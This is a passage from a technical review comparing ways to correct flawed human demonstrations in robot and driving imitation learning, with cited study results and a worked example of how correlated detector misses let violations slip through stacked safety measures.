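In the table, E marks entries based on experiments, and R marks entries based on reasoning, including the arithmetic above. Many of the experiments used simulators or few trials.

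| Correction | Slips | Shared habits | Violations under stress | Outside judgment | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data | Easier to outvote (R) | No change (R) | Same rate (R) | None | Operators' time | Larger log, slightly worse clone (E) |
| Filtering | Removes many (E) | Needs a written rule or outside grader (R) | Removes many, along with sound decisions (R) | What counts as flawed | Lost examples | Loses rare situations (R) |
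| Relabeling | Replaces most (R) | Remain if the labeler shares them (R) | Replaces those due to pressure (R) | The labeler's standard | A label for every record | Imprecise labels (E) |
| Takeover | Corrects the clone's own mistakes (E) | Remain if the supervisor shares them (R) | Corrects those the supervisor objects to in time (R) | When to step in | Live supervision | Clone copies hesitant rescues (E) |
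| Reinforcement learning | Reduces them (E) | Removes those the reward penalizes (E, automated demonstrator) | Removes those the reward penalizes (R) | What the reward counts | Practice or rewarded records, and tuning | Policy exploits gaps in the reward (E) |
| Blocking rule | Stops those it detects (R) | Stops those it detects (R) | Stops those it detects (R) | The rule and its limits | Reliable sensing, needless stops | Pushes the clone into unfamiliar states (E) |

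### Tests on the same imperfect data

A few studies have pitted corrections against each other. Kumar and colleagues compared cloning with *offline* reinforcement learning, which applies a reward to a fixed log without any further practice. Their bound for it is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^\ast|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^\ast|S|H}{N}$$

Both terms shrink as the log grows, so in theory enough data overcomes the operators' flaws, provided the reward is right and the good actions appear in the log. $C^\ast$ is the largest ratio between how often an ideal operator would take some action in some state and how often that action appears there in the log. If every driver rolls through the stop sign, the log never contains a full stop, so $C^\ast$ is infinite and the guarantee is useless.

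Filtering makes the log better for cloning, but the same measure shows that it makes the log worse for offline reinforcement learning. If we treat all the stressful situations as one state, correct actions under stress would make up 5 percent of an ideal operator's decisions. They make up 4 percent of the records in the original log, a ratio of 1.25, but only 2.5 percent in the filtered log, a ratio of about 2.

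Offline reinforcement learning helped most when errors were scattered. Kumar and colleagues trained it on records from deliberately noisy programs for three simulated grasping tasks, and it succeeded 86 to 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 to 33 percent for cloning an equal amount of expert data. The noisy runs included what happened off the usual path, and the algorithm could learn from the reward which moves led back.

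With expert demonstrations by people, reinforcement learning's advantage over cloning mostly disappeared. On four tasks for a simulated hand, it did better than cloning at hammering (78 to 71 percent), worse at opening a door (79 to 86 percent), and about even at turning a pen, and both scored zero on the fourth. Without careful tuning, reinforcement learning often did worse than cloning. *MAC-v2* (2026) likewise describes cloning as a strong baseline that is hard to improve on with offline reinforcement learning when most demonstrations are successful.

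The comparison changes when the data include failed attempts. In *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?*, Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) started with cloned policies that succeeded 30 to 65 percent of the time on six simulated tasks. The robots then made 200 attempts per round for 10 to 20 rounds. Cloning all the attempts worked worst, because the policy copied its own failures. Cloning only the successes helped at first and then stalled. Reinforcement learning, which also used the failures, improved the most and gained more from larger batches. On a real robot that hung tape on a hook, it raised the success rate by 30 percent in three rounds.

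Attarian, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering*, found much the same with a more recent policy. They compared further cloning of successful runs with a *critic*, a network that predicts success and steers the policy while it runs. Given only successful runs, the two did equally well. When the 500 runs included failures, the critic did better, and adding 1,000 more failures to the original 500 successes helped further. The method they used to train the critic from a fixed log made little difference. These failures were the robot's own, though, not flawed human work.

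The most relevant comparisons involve imperfect human takeovers. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, combined cloning and reinforcement learning in a method called SiLRI. It uses the spread of people's actions to decide how closely to copy them:

$$\lVert \pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert \le \kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the policy's action in state $s$, $\beta(s)$ is the average human action in that state, $\sigma_\beta(s)$ is the spread of the human actions, and $\kappa$ is a constant. The policy must stay close to the human average where people act consistently, but it can follow the reward where they vary.

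One task was to hang a decorative knot on a small hook, which people also found awkward. HG-DAgger, the takeover method that copies every correction, led for the first ten minutes because copying gave it a fast start, but its success rate dropped to 40 percent as clumsy corrections accumulated. SiLRI reached 100 percent after an hour. Two other reinforcement-learning methods never completed the task unaided in the final test.

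Zhao and colleagues also compared a skilled operator, who took 99 steps to complete a task, with an unskilled one, who took 125. After about an hour, SiLRI averaged 74 percent success across the two operators, while HG-DAgger averaged 63 percent and varied much more. These results come from only one training run per operator.

SiLRI's rule suits slips and hesitation. But it would preserve a shared habit, as would the filters that look for disagreement, because the actions of people who all roll through a stop sign in the same way vary little.

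*ROVE* compared four ways of learning from takeovers on a humanoid robot that erased a whiteboard and put bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger often moved hesitantly and did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on the original demonstrations. *ROVE*'s reinforcement-learning method had the best average, ahead of Recap and of a filter that used the same critic to select what to clone. Over three rounds, its success rate rose from 45 to 80 percent on the whiteboard and from 57 to 87 percent with the toaster.

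The method depends on judging when the operator has stopped fumbling and started to help, and the reward includes a penalty at that moment. In a version with a longer planning window, whiteboard success fell from 13 of 20 trials to 10 of 20 when the penalty was moved to the start of the takeover, a difference that could easily be chance.

When the operator's advantage is better information, which method works better depends partly on how predictably the machine moves. In tests with simulated bodies, Song and colleagues found that imitation competed well with reinforcement learning when movements were predictable, but less well as they added random noise to the motors.

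All these head-to-head studies measure task success, and a run can succeed despite a violation. They therefore provide good evidence about slips and clumsiness, but little about which correction best removes violations.

### Combining corrections

Developers seldom rely on one correction. *GR-RL* (2025) trains a model of task progress, uses it to filter out harmful parts of human demonstrations, adds mirrored copies of the rest, and then has the robot practice with a reward. *RoboPrompt* (2026) filters the runs in which a person steered the robot. The robot made more progress on all three tasks, and moved less jerkily, when it was trained on 20 smooth successful runs than when it was trained on 20 successful runs chosen at random.

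Some of these fixes interfere with each other. A filter that deletes failures removes examples that a critic needs, so it makes sense to train the critic on the whole log and clone only the filtered part. A blocking rule can create unfamiliar states that a clone handles badly. Engineers could reduce this problem by running the clone with the rule switched on and collecting corrections in the states it reaches.

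Stacking a cloned policy, a reward and a blocking rule looks very safe if their failures are independent. Suppose the rule's detector misses 5 percent of situations. If the misses have nothing to do with the violations, about 10 of the original 195 get through. In general, with $V$ for a violation and $M$ for a miss,

$$P(V\text{ and }M)=P(V)\,P(M)+\operatorname{Cov}(V,M)$$

The last term, the covariance, is zero only if misses are no more common where violations are more common. There is good reason to expect misses to be more common there, since spray from a truck, for example, can hurry a driver and blind a camera at the same time. Suppose the detector still misses 500 of the 10,000 situations, but 300 of them are among the 500 stressful ones. It then misses 60 of the 100 stressed violations and 2 of the 95 calm ones, for a total of 62 missed violations instead of 10.

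If the reward and the blocking rule use the same detector, they miss the same violations. At best, training removes the 133 violations that the detector catches and leaves the other 62, none of which the blocking rule stops. A blocking rule with a separate detector that missed 5 percent at random would let about 3 of the 62 through. Training could even increase the 62, since nothing penalizes them, although a penalty for departing from the operators' actions would limit this. Dagda and colleagues used one vision model to describe the scene for both training and testing, so a pedestrian it missed could not affect the reward or the score.

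Separate sensors help with this, but the judgments behind the corrections can still share a source. In a takeover system, the supervisor may also decide which runs count as successes, so the controller is also rewarded for a habit the supervisor fails to correct. A rule that measures the gap to the next car by radar would not share a camera's blind spots. But if engineers set the permitted gap from records of everyday driving, as in the study behind Hasuo's sample values, the rule could still allow drivers' habit of following too closely.
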